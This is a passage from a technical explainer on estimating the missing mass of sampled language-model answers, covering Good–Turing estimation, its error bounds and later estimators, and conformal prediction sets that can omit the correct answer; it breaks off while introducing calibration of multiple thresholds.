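# Missing mass in sampled language model answers, and why prediction sets can omit the correct one

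## Why a set of sampled answers can omit the correct one

A language model writes an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment, and the software that runs it picks one partly at random. Asking the same question ten times can therefore produce several different answers. Researchers use this variation to measure uncertainty, treating agreement among the ten as a sign that the answer is right and disagreement as a sign that it may be wrong. Some also turn the samples into a *prediction set*, a list of answers to one question that replaces a single answer. They aim to include a correct answer in the list for a chosen share of questions, such as 90%.

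A list made from sampled answers can contain only answers the model produced. If the model never produced the correct answer, no rule for choosing among the samples can put it on the list. It is harder to determine whether the samples can indicate such an omission. The main tool for studying this is estimation of the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. Statisticians have been estimating it since the 1950s.

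### From texts to answers

For a fixed question and fixed settings, a language model defines a probability distribution over answers, and each request draws one answer from it. The most important setting here is temperature. At zero, the model returns its most likely continuation every time, and higher values make the answers more varied. The number of answers drawn for a question is the *sampling budget*.

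Different wordings of the same answer complicate counting the draws. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which are three texts with the same answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) had already described the usual remedy in *Semantic Uncertainty*, which is to draw several texts, group those with the same meaning, and work with the groups. Such a group is an *answer cluster*. They count two texts as having the same meaning if each entails the other.

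Answers can also be grouped in other ways. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, ask a small language model whether two answers are equivalent. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, converts each text into a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and adds the text to a cluster if its vector is close enough to that of the cluster's first member.

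None of these ways of grouping answers is exact. A Llama 2 model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The procedure of Farquhar and colleagues counted these as two answers, though most readers would see one. Splitting answers too finely in this way adds rare answers that are only rewordings of others. If the grouping is too coarse, it can count a wrong answer as the correct one, so that the correct answer seems to be in the sample when it is not.

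### Prediction sets with a guarantee

*Coverage* is the share of questions whose prediction set contains a correct answer. The user picks an error level α, the share of misses they will accept, and the coverage target is 1 − α. Most methods that aim at such a target use *split conformal prediction*. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces this method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. It works with any predictive model and takes four steps.

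1. Choose a score for each pair of question and answer, higher when the answer looks less plausible. With sampled answers, a simple score is one minus the share of draws that fell into that answer's cluster.
2. Take n held-out questions whose correct answers are known, and compute the score of the correct answer to each.
3. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest and take the one at rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
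4. For a new question, return every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 held-out questions and α = 0.1, the rank is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th lowest score. With only eight questions, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight scores, so the convention is to set the threshold to infinity and include every answer.

The new question's set is guaranteed to contain its correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. Adding the score of that correct answer to the 99 others gives 100 scores. If the new question is of the same kind as the held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted order. It therefore has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 90, which puts the correct answer in the set. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't require a good model or a sensible score. Angelopoulos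 and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that even a score of pure random noise would give valid sets, though they would be large and useless.

The held-out questions and the new question are "of the same kind" if they are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Questions drawn independently from one pool are exchangeable. If the held-out questions come from a pub quiz and the new ones from a hospital ward, they are not exchangeable, and the guarantee no longer holds.

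The guarantee is also an average over both the choice of held-out questions and the new questions. Because it averages over the choice of held-out questions, any one threshold gives coverage somewhat above or below the target. With 1,000 held-out questions and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 88% to 92%. To illustrate the average over new questions, they describe a population in which 90% of people belong to one group and 10% to another. A method that always covers the first group and never covers the second still meets the 90% target. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the target coverage separately for every possible input. The guarantee therefore doesn't help a user whose question falls in an uncovered group, and questions whose correct answer the model rarely or never produces are obvious candidates for such a group.

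### Ten draws

Suppose ten draws for one question give answer A five times, answer B twice, and answers C, D and E once each. If an answer's score is one minus its share of the draws, A scores 0.5, B scores 0.8, and the other three score 0.9. A threshold of 0.6 returns {A}, 0.8 returns {A, B}, and 0.9 returns all five answers.

Raising the threshold adds B to the prediction set, then C, D and E, after which no sampled answers are left to add. A threshold of 0.8 or more is therefore enough to include the correct answer if it is B, but no threshold is enough if it is F, because the ten draws did not include F.

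This looks like a contradiction, since the guarantee was supposed to hold for any model and any score. The catch is in step 4, which returns *every* answer with a low enough score, and so presupposes that a computer can go through every possible answer. For an image classifier with a thousand labels it can, and the correct label is always among the candidates. Free text has no such list. F has a share of zero and a score of 1, and so does every other text that the model did not happen to produce. A threshold of 1 would let F in along with all of them, and Noorani and colleagues note that nobody can list or usefully describe a set like that. In practice, then, a method cuts the set down to the sampled answers, while the theorem applies to the set before the cut. (Noorani and colleagues propose a catch-all label that stands for everything cut away.)

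Drawing more answers reduces the chance of missing the correct one. If the model gives an answer probability p, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. A 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once requires (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). That is 29 draws for p = 0.1 and 299 for p = 0.01.

| Probability the model gives the answer | Chance that 10 draws miss it | Chance that 50 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
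|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.5% | 29 |
| 0.01 | 90% | 61% | 299 |
| 0.001 | 99% | 95% | 2,995 |

For small p, it takes about 3/p draws to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer with probability p at least once. Each draw is a full run of the model, and studies use fairly few. Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers per question for short answers, Noorani and colleagues average between 7 and 30 in their main experiments, and Azizi samples 50. Samples of this size will usually include an answer with probability 0.1, though ten draws still miss it about a third of the time. An answer with probability 0.01 is more likely than not to be missed even with 50 draws. If the model gives the correct answer zero probability, it will never appear, however many draws are made.

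### Missing mass is not the chance of a missing answer

Two different quantities are in play by now, and much of the difficulty with the subject comes from treating them as one.

The *missing mass* is the sum of π(y) over all answers y not yet sampled, where π(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y. A *sampling failure* occurs when none of the sampled answers to a question is correct, and the sampling-failure rate is the fraction of questions where this happens.

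If the model's real probabilities in the ten-draw example are 0.40 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.06 for C, 0.05 for D, 0.04 for E and 0.02 for F, with the remaining 0.28 spread over other answers, the missing mass after the ten draws is 0.30. It is 0.30 whether the correct answer is A, which was sampled, or F, which was not, but there is a sampling failure only if it is F. The missing mass depends on the model and the sample, while a sampling failure also depends on which answer is correct, and the sample contains no independent information about that.

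The missing mass equals the chance of a sampling failure if the model's distribution π matches the true one. Let p(y) be the probability that y is the correct answer, given the question. Once the sample is drawn, the chance that it omits the correct answer is the sum of p(y) over the unsampled answers. The missing mass is the same sum with π in place of p. Noorani and colleagues derive the principles of their method in this idealised setting, where they define missing mass as the probability that the correct answer is not in the sample. When they turn to real models, they drop the assumption and use the term for the unsampled share of the model's own distribution. Readers can easily confuse the two meanings.

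Taken literally, the assumption that the model matches p is unrealistic for a question with one settled answer, because p puts all its probability on that answer and a model that matched it would never be wrong. A more plausible, weaker condition is that the model's probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among all the answers to which it gives a probability of 10%, one in ten is correct, and likewise at every other level. The average missing mass over many questions then equals the sampling-failure rate, because the chance that n draws miss an answer depends only on the probability the model gives it. But this equality again holds only on average. A calibrated model can still have a large missing mass on a question where the sample already contains the correct answer, and a small one where it does not.

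The assumption fails worst when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The missing mass is almost zero because the sample contains nearly every answer the model would produce. But every sample omits the correct answer, so every sample is a sampling failure.

In a similar case from Azizi's records, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was asked which European city is home to the Museum of Bags and Purses. The correct answer is Amsterdam. The model gave 50 answers, ten to each of five rewordings of the question, of which 36 were Antwerp and 14 were Madrid. If other cities had held 6% of the model's probability, the chance of 50 draws missing them all would have been below 5%, so the missing mass was probably small. A second question from the same records asked who directed *The Last King of Scotland* and two other films. Of the 50 answers, 48 correctly named Kevin Macdonald, one named Andy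 Anderson and one named Mike Leigh. The Good–Turing estimate, the standard estimate of missing mass, is based on the number of answers that occur exactly once, so it is higher for the second question, even though only that question's sample contains the correct answer. These two examples show that the estimate can order questions the wrong way, but not how often it does.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

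There is decent evidence that disagreement among sampled answers helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Farquhar and colleagues measured disagreement with semantic entropy, which grows as the samples spread more evenly over more answer clusters. They evaluated it using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The average over 30 combinations of model and task was 0.790. They warn that the method does not help where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

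Semantic entropy gives almost no signal on questions chosen for such misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested it with five answers per question on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that people often get wrong, and reported a score of 0.58.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had got wrong and drew 15 more answers to each at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error *self-consistent* if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer, so the 15 samples for a self-consistent error always omit the correct answer. The missing mass need not be tiny, since an answer with a probability of 82% comes up 15 times in a row about once in twenty tries. Across Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, ordinary errors became much rarer as model size increased, while self-consistent errors stayed about as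 frequent or became slightly more frequent. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the results don't show whether the pattern continues in frontier models.

For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on ordinary errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The drop is unsurprising, because semantic entropy measures disagreement among samples and Tan and colleagues selected the self-consistent errors for their lack of disagreement. A detector based on the probabilities of the words in the answer also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.63, which is more informative because that detector needs no repeated sampling. A different model was more useful, since Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Evidence of an error therefore often exists, but outside the distribution from which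 the samples come.

Reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, seem to have the same effect. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, using two sizes of Qwen3, whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the model's weights. With reasoning on, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, the number of distinct answers from the smaller model fell from 522 to 339. Part of such a fall occurs because the model is right more often, but the rise in coincidence remained when Althoubi compared only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

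Althoubi did not measure missing mass, but when wrong answers coincide more often, the sample contains fewer of the stray answers that estimates of missing mass are based on. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore probably makes sampling failures less common overall, but harder to detect from the samples when they do occur.

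## 1953 to 2025: estimating the probability of what has not been seen

The missing mass, the total probability of the answers a sample missed, can be estimated from the sample even though it contains none of those answers. The standard method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, divides the number of *singletons*, the answers that occur exactly once, by the number of draws. For ten draws with three singletons, the estimate is 0.3.

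Alan Turing developed the idea at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, while working on the German navy's Enigma cipher. *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* (McAllester and Schapire, 2000) retells the story from an account by Turing's colleague I. J. Good. Part of the Enigma key was a three-letter sequence, which the Germans chose from a book that listed all such sequences in random order. They chose some entries more than others, because the book tended to open where its binding had creased and people often took the entry at the top of that page. Turing had a sample of the entries used so far and wanted to know the probability that the current, unknown entry was one of them. The missing mass is one minus that probability.

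Good published the method in 1953, with Turing's permission, in a paper about species populations. Like the codebreakers, an ecologist collecting butterflies needs to estimate the probability of something not yet seen, in this case that the next specimen belongs to a species not yet caught. Linguists later used the estimate for words that do not occur in a body of text. When the method is applied to a language model, each answer cluster is treated as a species.

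### Why singletons measure the unseen

Suppose a researcher sets aside one of t draws. Its answer is new relative to the other t − 1 draws only if it is a singleton, meaning that it occurs nowhere else in the sample. Repeating this for every draw gives the share of draws that would have been new, which is the number of singletons divided by t. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, mention this interpretation alongside Good's own derivation, which treats the unknown probabilities as if they were random.

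The algebra is short. All t draws miss an answer of probability p with probability (1 − p)^t, and in that case the answer adds p to the missing mass. The expected missing mass is therefore

Σ p(1 − p)^t,

summed over all answers. The same answer occurs exactly once with probability t·p(1 − p)^(t−1), because its one occurrence can fall on any of the t draws and the remaining t − 1 must miss it. Adding this up over all answers gives the expected number of singletons, and dividing by t leaves

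Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1).

The two sums differ only in the exponent. On average, the estimate from t draws exactly equals the missing mass after t − 1 draws. This holds for any number of possible answers and any distribution of the model's probability over them, as long as the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Answers from a language model meet this condition if every request uses the same question and settings and no request includes an earlier answer. Azizi's samples depart from it slightly, because each mixes answers to several rewordings of the question.

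The estimate is slightly too high on average because the missing mass never rises as draws accumulate. Subtracting one sum from the other gives an average excess of Σ p²(1 − p)^(t−1). McAllester and Schapire show that this equals the expected total probability of the singletons, divided by t. That total cannot exceed 1, so the average excess is at most 1/t.

### A worked distribution

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with probability 0.5, one with 0.2, one with 0.1, and twenty more with 0.01 each. After ten draws, the expected missing mass is 0.238. The twenty rare answers together contribute 0.181, the answers with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1 contribute 0.021 and 0.035, and the most likely answer contributes almost nothing. The expected estimate is 0.249, so on average it is too high by 0.012, far below the limit of 0.1.

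The table repeats the calculation for other sampling budgets. Its last column gives the typical error of a single estimate, measured as the root-mean-square difference between the estimate and the actual missing mass of the same sample.

| Draws | Expected missing mass | Expected estimate | Typical error of one estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.371 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.238 | 0.249 | 0.17 |
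| 20 | 0.178 | 0.182 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.122 | 0.123 | 0.06 |

With ten draws, the typical error of the Good–Turing estimate is about fifteen times its bias, which is the average amount by which it overestimates the missing mass. Most of the error at these sample sizes therefore comes from scatter between samples. With five draws, the typical error is nearly as large as the missing mass itself.

The ten draws in the previous section gave answer A five times, B twice, and C, D and E once each, so the estimate is 0.3. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and D and E are two of the twenty rare answers, the sampled answers hold 0.82 of the probability and the true missing mass is 0.18. Under the probabilities assigned in the previous section, the missing mass was 0.30. The sample is the same in both cases, so any formula applied to it gives the same estimate.

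The estimate is coarse, as the extreme cases show. If all ten draws agree, there are no singletons, so the estimate is 0. But a model whose most likely answer has probability 0.74 still produces that answer ten times in a row about 5% of the time, and the missing mass is then 0.26. If all ten draws differ, the estimate is 1, which must be too high because the sampled answers themselves have some probability.

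Averaging over questions removes most of the scatter. For 1,000 questions like the worked one, with ten draws each, the average estimate would typically fall within about 0.005 of its expected value, and the small bias would then be a larger error than the scatter. Ten draws per question can therefore measure the average missing mass of a whole question set quite well, but they give little information about any one question. A method that decides question by question whether to trust the sample needs accurate estimates for individual questions, which are harder to get.

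### Answers seen once, twice or five times

Turing and Good wanted more than the missing mass. They also wanted the probability of the entries that had already turned up, and the same argument supplies it. Put one draw aside again. Its answer occurs r times among the remaining draws if it occurs r + 1 times in the full sample. The estimated total probability of all answers seen r times is therefore

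(r + 1) × (number of answers seen r + 1 times) / t.

Setting r = 0 gives back the number of singletons divided by t. The probability of one particular answer seen r times is the total probability of all such answers divided by how many there are.

In the ten-draw sample, the three singletons make up 0.3 of the draws. Because only B occurs twice, the formula lowers their combined probability to 2 × 1/10 = 0.2, or about 0.067 each instead of 0.1. Lowering the estimate makes sense, since some of the rare answers in a sample are there by luck. The formula's estimates for the other answers are badly wrong.

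| Times seen | Answers | Combined share of the draws | Good–Turing estimate of their combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all unsampled answers | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | C, D, E | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | B | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | A | 0.5 | 0 |

No answer occurs three times, so B, which occurs twice, gets a probability of zero. A also gets zero, because no answer occurs six times. The 0.5 goes to answers seen four times, of which there are none. The column still adds up to 1. Wagner, Viswanath and Kulkarni point out this oddity in *Strong Consistency of the Good-Turing Estimator* and prove that the errors, added up over all values of r, vanish as the sample grows. Their proof covers samples in which every answer is rare, with a probability of the order of 1/t, so it does not apply to a model that gives one answer much more often than the others.

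Good knew of the problem and proposed smoothing the counts, which means replacing the jagged sequence 3, 1, 0, 0, 1 with a gently falling curve. *Besting Good–Turing* (Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues, 2025) explains that none of the several ways to draw such a curve has much theoretical justification, and that the results are sensitive to the choice. Practitioners therefore often use the formula only for rare items and keep the plain share of draws for common ones, which means they have to pick a cut-off.

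The estimate of the missing mass mostly avoids this problem because it uses only the number of singletons, which is usually the largest and steadiest of the counts. Methods for language models have adopted this estimate from Good's paper but little else, apart from using the *doubletons*, the answers seen exactly twice, to estimate how fast the missing mass falls with further draws.

### A probability, not a number of answers

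The missing mass does not determine how many answers remain unseen. In the worked distribution, 18 unsampled answers share the missing 0.18, but a single unsampled answer with probability 0.18 would give the same missing mass. A million more unsampled answers with a combined probability of 0.001 would hardly change it.

In 1956, Good and G. H. Toulmin estimated how many new kinds would appear in a second sample as large as the first. Their estimate is the number of kinds seen once, minus the number seen twice, plus the number seen three times, and so on with alternating signs. The classic data come from Alexander Corbet, who trapped butterflies in Malaya for two years in the 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and 24 four times. Continuing the sum through species caught 15 times gives an estimate of 75 new species for another two years of trapping, the same figure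 that the statistician Ronald Fisher had already given Corbet.

For the ten-draw sample, the formula gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3 new answers in ten further draws. The correct expected number under the worked distribution is 1.7. The formula is less reliable when the second sample is larger than the first. If it is twice the size, each count is multiplied by a power of two, and the formula gives 6 − 4 + 32 = 34 new answers from 20 draws. Later statisticians damped the series to prevent such extreme estimates, but the number of unseen kinds remains harder to estimate than their total probability. That probability, the missing mass, concerns only the next draw, so estimating it requires no extrapolation.

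### How large the error can be

The 1953 theory dealt with averages. McAllester and Schapire proved bounds that hold with high probability for a single sample, whatever the distribution. They used Colin McDiarmid's inequality, which shows that a quantity stays close to its average if changing one draw can change it only slightly. The Good–Turing estimate meets this condition because replacing one draw changes the number of singletons by at most two. The missing mass can change much more. If an answer with probability 0.5 occurs only once and that draw is replaced, the missing mass can rise by 0.5. McAllester and Schapire proved that high-probability answers almost never occur so rarely in a large sample, and they allowed for the exceptions in their bound.

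They found that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the missing mass after t draws exceeds the estimate by at most 4.56 × √(ln(3/γ)/t). For 1,000 draws and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this limit is 0.29. Their bound on the error in both directions contains an extra logarithm and comes to about 2 for the same numbers, although the missing mass and its estimate can't differ by more than 1.

Three years later, *Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass and for Histogram Rule Error* (McAllester and Ortiz, 2003) gave a tighter bound. Draws that miss one answer must land on others, so the absence of one answer makes the absence of another less likely. Because of this property, called negative association, a proof can treat the absences as independent without understating the risk of a large deviation. The missing mass then lies more than ε above its average with probability at most e^(−tε²),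 and the same limit holds for lying more than ε below it.

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a paper about singletons in training data, combine this with related results into one convenient bound. They add up three gaps:

- The missing mass lies within √(ln(4/γ)/t) of its average.
- The estimate lies within √2 times that distance of its own average.
- The two averages differ by at most 1/t.

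Since 1 + √2 is just under 2.42, the sum gives

|missing mass − estimate| ≤ 1/t + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/t)

with probability at least 1 − γ. At 95% confidence, ln(4/γ) is ln 80, or 4.38. For 20 draws the bound is 0.05 + 2.42 × 0.468 = 1.18. This excludes nothing, because the gap between two numbers from 0 to 1 is never larger than 1. For 50 draws the bound is 0.74. An estimate of 0.1 would then rule out a missing mass above 0.84, and an estimate of 0.3 would still rule out nothing. Only with 1,000 draws does it come down to 0.16, and getting it to 0.1 takes about 2,600.

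So no published method that draws a few dozen answers can use this inequality to give a useful guarantee for a single question. The estimate is still better than 0.74 suggests, because the bound has to cover every possible distribution and several steps in its derivation are loose. In the worked distribution, the typical error was 0.06 at 50 draws.

*Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (Skorski, 2021) shows that the estimator's average squared error after t draws is at most about 0.608/t, plus a term of order 1/t² that matters less as t grows. Ignoring that term, the square root of the bound is about 0.78/√t, or 0.11 at 50 draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) had placed the constant between 0.608 and 0.618. It also proved that no estimator can have a worst-case average squared error below 0.25/t.

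| Draws | 95% bound from Kalai and Vempala | Worst typical error of Good–Turing (approximate) | Lower limit on the worst typical error of any estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Skorski also identified the distribution that produces the largest error. It has about 1.17t equally likely answers, or some 59 for 50 draws. A language model with this distribution would be close to guessing. Where fewer answers are possible, the error is smaller, and the worst case has one dominant answer, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the others. That shape is more typical of a model that gives one answer much more often than the rest.

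A general inequality, Chebyshev's, turns Skorski's figure into another 95% bound, of roughly 0.49 at 50 draws. This is better than 0.74 but still wide. Statisticians can get narrower intervals from the distribution that the estimate approaches in large samples, the route described in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing’s Estimator* (2025). Such intervals depend on the counts actually observed. As a rough check, put the three singletons and one doubleton of the ten-draw sample into Skorski's formula for the average squared error:

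(2 × 1/10 + 0.3 × 0.7)/10 = 0.041.

The square root is 0.20, and two standard errors on either side of 0.3 give a range from 0 to 0.7. A large-sample approximation is hardly trustworthy at ten draws, but it agrees with the other evidence that the sample is compatible with almost any missing mass except a very large one.

### Small missing masses and the impossibility result

All these bounds concern the absolute gap between the estimate and the truth. If the missing mass is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.01, the gap is only 0.009, but the estimate is ten times too high. Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no estimator can get the ratio of estimate to truth right for every distribution, however many draws it uses.

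Their theorem holds for a fixed positive number ε and a fixed increasing sequence of sample sizes. For every estimator, there is a distribution over the positive integers for which, at every sample size in the sequence, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass differs from 1 by more than ε with probability greater than ε. The distribution may depend on the estimator, but it is the same for all the sample sizes. In the proof, ε is 0.0001 and the sample sizes start at 13 and double each time.

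The proof starts from the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It gives answer 1 the 1/2 and splits each later probability in the ratio one to three between two answers, either of which may get the larger part. Answers 2 and 3, for example, share the 1/4, so one has probability 1/16 and the other 3/16. Suppose that 13 draws contain only answers 1 and 2. The missing mass is then the probability of answer 3, either 3/16 or 1/16, plus 1/4 for all the later answers. This gives 0.4375 or 0.3125, a ratio of seven to five. An estimator returns a single number for this sample, which cannot be close to both values.

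Samples of this kind are rare, but their probability stays above a fixed minimum throughout the sequence. At each sample size, at least one way of making the next split makes the estimator fail. Mossel and Ohannessian choose that split and move on to the next pair. Together, these choices define a distribution on which the estimator keeps failing.

The theorem guarantees only that the error exceeds 0.01% with a probability above 0.01%, and values that small would be negligible in practice. Mossel and Ohannessian did not try hard to find the largest ε for which the theorem holds. The result matters because the failure persists as the sample grows and affects every estimator. Earlier work had shown that the Good–Turing estimate fails in this way on geometric distributions, where each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, but a better formula might still have succeeded.

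The theorem is consistent with the bounds on absolute error, which hold for every distribution. It also allows accurate relative estimates for restricted families of distributions. If the probabilities fall off slowly, as word frequencies roughly do, the ratio of the Good–Turing estimate to the missing mass approaches 1. In such distributions many rare answers make up the missing mass, so the chance variation in which ones appear averages out. In a geometric distribution the missing mass is mostly the probability of the few most likely unseen answers, so drawing one of them changes it substantially.

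Twenty answers to a factual question are too few to show which of these shapes the model's distribution has. A more basic limit with samples this small is that the smallest estimate above zero from t draws is 1/t, or 0.02 for 50 draws and 0.1 for ten. With ten draws, missing masses of 0.001 and 0.01 will both usually produce an estimate of 0. This may not matter much for a prediction set with a 90% target, since both values are small compared with the 10% of misses that the user accepts, but it matters to anyone who wants near-certainty that no important answer is missing.

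### Later estimators

The limit of 0.25/t means that no estimator can improve much on Good–Turing in the worst case. At 50 draws, Good–Turing's worst typical error is 0.11, and no estimator could reduce it below 0.07. There may be more to gain on particular distributions, where two recent lines of work have found improvements.

Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, derived an exact expression for the expected missing mass. Write Φ₁ for the number of singletons, Φ₂ for the number of doubletons, and so on. Replacing expected counts by observed ones gives the estimate

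Φ₁/t − Φ₂/C(t, 2) + Φ₃/C(t, 3) − …,

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of t. The Good–Turing estimate is the leading term. The full series leaves a bias that shrinks exponentially with the number of draws. In the worked distribution, ten draws are enough to reduce the bias from 0.012 to 0.0005.

Correcting the bias helps very little, because bias is not the main problem. For the ten-draw sample, the series gives 0.3 − 1/45 + 1/252 = 0.282, still far from 0.18. In Lee and Böhme's experiments, the series had about the same average squared error as Good–Turing, and a slightly higher one at their smallest sample size. McAllester and Schapire had already described a simpler correction using the doubletons in 2000 and judged it not worth making.

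Lee and Böhme's expression can be rewritten in many equivalent ways, each suggesting an estimator with its own balance of bias and scatter. They wrote a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidates and keeps the best, to search for the estimator with the lowest average squared error. Since the true distribution is unknown, the program has to score candidates against a distribution reconstructed from the sample, and the reconstruction relies on Good–Turing. Across their main experiments, the average squared error of the selected estimators was roughly 80% of Good–Turing's.

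Their smallest test, with 50 draws from six kinds of distribution over 100 classes, is close to the sampling budgets considered here. The average squared error was between 50% and 93% of the Good–Turing figure, depending on the distribution. This is a moderate improvement, with the typical error falling from 0.081 to 0.058 in the best case and from 0.082 to 0.079 in the worst.

Lee and Böhme's result may not carry over to language models. The distributions in their test were fairly flat. The most lopsided of the four fixed ones gives its most common class a probability of 0.19, whereas a model often gives one answer more than half. With fewer draws, the program has less data from which to reconstruct the distribution, and an estimator tuned to the wrong distribution can be much worse than none. When Lee and Böhme applied estimators evolved on that lopsided distribution to a uniform one, the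 scatter of the estimates increased enormously. A search also took about seven minutes on average in their main experiments, while counting singletons takes no noticeable time.

Han and colleagues set out to replace the whole Good–Turing method, including the formula for answers seen r times. Their estimator treats the probabilities of the possible answers as draws from an unknown distribution. It uses maximum likelihood to find the distribution that makes the observed counts most likely, then gives each answer the average probability expected for its count. The estimates increase smoothly with the count, so an answer seen twice is never rated less probable than one seen once, and the zeros for A and B disappear.

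The advantage is provable for large samples. Han and colleagues compare each estimator with an ideal one that knows the true probabilities but not which answer has which. Their estimator's shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to t^(−2/3). They prove that, with many possible answers, the shortfall of the usual modified form of Good–Turing cannot shrink faster than about t^(−1/2). But the guarantee for their estimator also includes the fourteenth power of a logarithm. For 50 draws and 100 possible answers, that factor is about ten trillion, so the theorem gives no useful bound for samples of this size.

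The experiments also differ greatly from drawing ten answers per question. The synthetic ones used between 1,000 and 50,000 draws from 10,000 possible symbols, and the real data were the words of *Hamlet* and *The Fellowship of the Ring* and figures from the US census. The new estimator usually had the smaller error, measured across the whole list of probabilities rather than the missing mass alone. On the synthetic distributions that resemble word frequencies, however, Good–Turing was more accurate at the smaller sample sizes and less accurate at the larger ones. The new method also requires the number of possible answers, which is unknown for free text.

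Neither line of work shows a gain below 50 draws, but one of Han and colleagues' side experiments suggests how small samples might yield more. They fitted the distribution of word probabilities to the full text of *Hamlet* and used it to estimate word frequencies in Shakespeare's other plays from a 20% sample of each. It beat Good–Turing on 32 of 38 plays, and on 18 it also beat the version fitted to the play's own sample, but it failed on Tolkien. Similarly, one could learn the typical shape of a model's answer distributions from thousands of earlier questions and apply it to ten draws on a new question, provided the new question resembles the earlier ones.

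## 2023 to early 2025: the first prediction sets built from sampled answers

The first methods for building prediction sets from sampled answers used held-out questions with known answers, called *calibration questions*, rather than estimating the missing mass. Researchers can use these questions to estimate how often sampling misses the correct answer, which they can't learn from the sampled answers to a single question. If a researcher draws 20 answers to each of 600 calibration questions and finds no correct answer for 90 of them, the sampling-failure rate is about 15%. How the method handles those 90 questions determines what its guarantee means.

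### From fixed lists to free text

Conformal prediction is easy to apply to a language model when the possible outputs can be listed. In *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (2023), Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger applied it to the next word. Their method adds words from the model's fixed vocabulary to the prediction set, most likely first, until their total probability passes a threshold. They set the threshold using texts in which the next word is known. The method works in much the same way for multiple-choice questions, where the options are the list. In both cases the correct item is always among the candidates.

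Free-text answers have no such list. In *Conformal Language Modeling*, Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023) avoided the need for one by calibrating the sampling procedure itself. For a new question, their procedure repeats three steps.

1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is too low or if it is too similar to an answer already in the set. Otherwise add it to the set.
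3. Stop if a score for the whole set has reached a threshold, or if the number of draws has reached a maximum. Otherwise draw again.

The quality of an answer is the probability the model gives its text, adjusted for length, and similarity measures shared wording. Quach and colleagues tried three ways to score the whole set, using the number of draws so far, the highest quality in the set or the sum of the qualities. They set the maximum at 20 draws in all their experiments.

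If each draw had a known probability p of being correct, the procedure could stop after ln α / ln(1 − p) draws, rounded up. This formula gave the earlier figure of 29 draws for p = 0.1 and a 5% risk of missing the answer. In practice p is unknown and varies between questions, so the procedure uses the score of the set to decide when to stop.

### Calibrating three thresholds at once

The procedure has three thresholds, for quality, similarity and stopping, which together make up a *configuration*. Split conformal prediction can set only one threshold, so Quach and colleagues used a framework called Learn Then Test, which treats each configuration as a hypothesis and tests it on the calibration questions.

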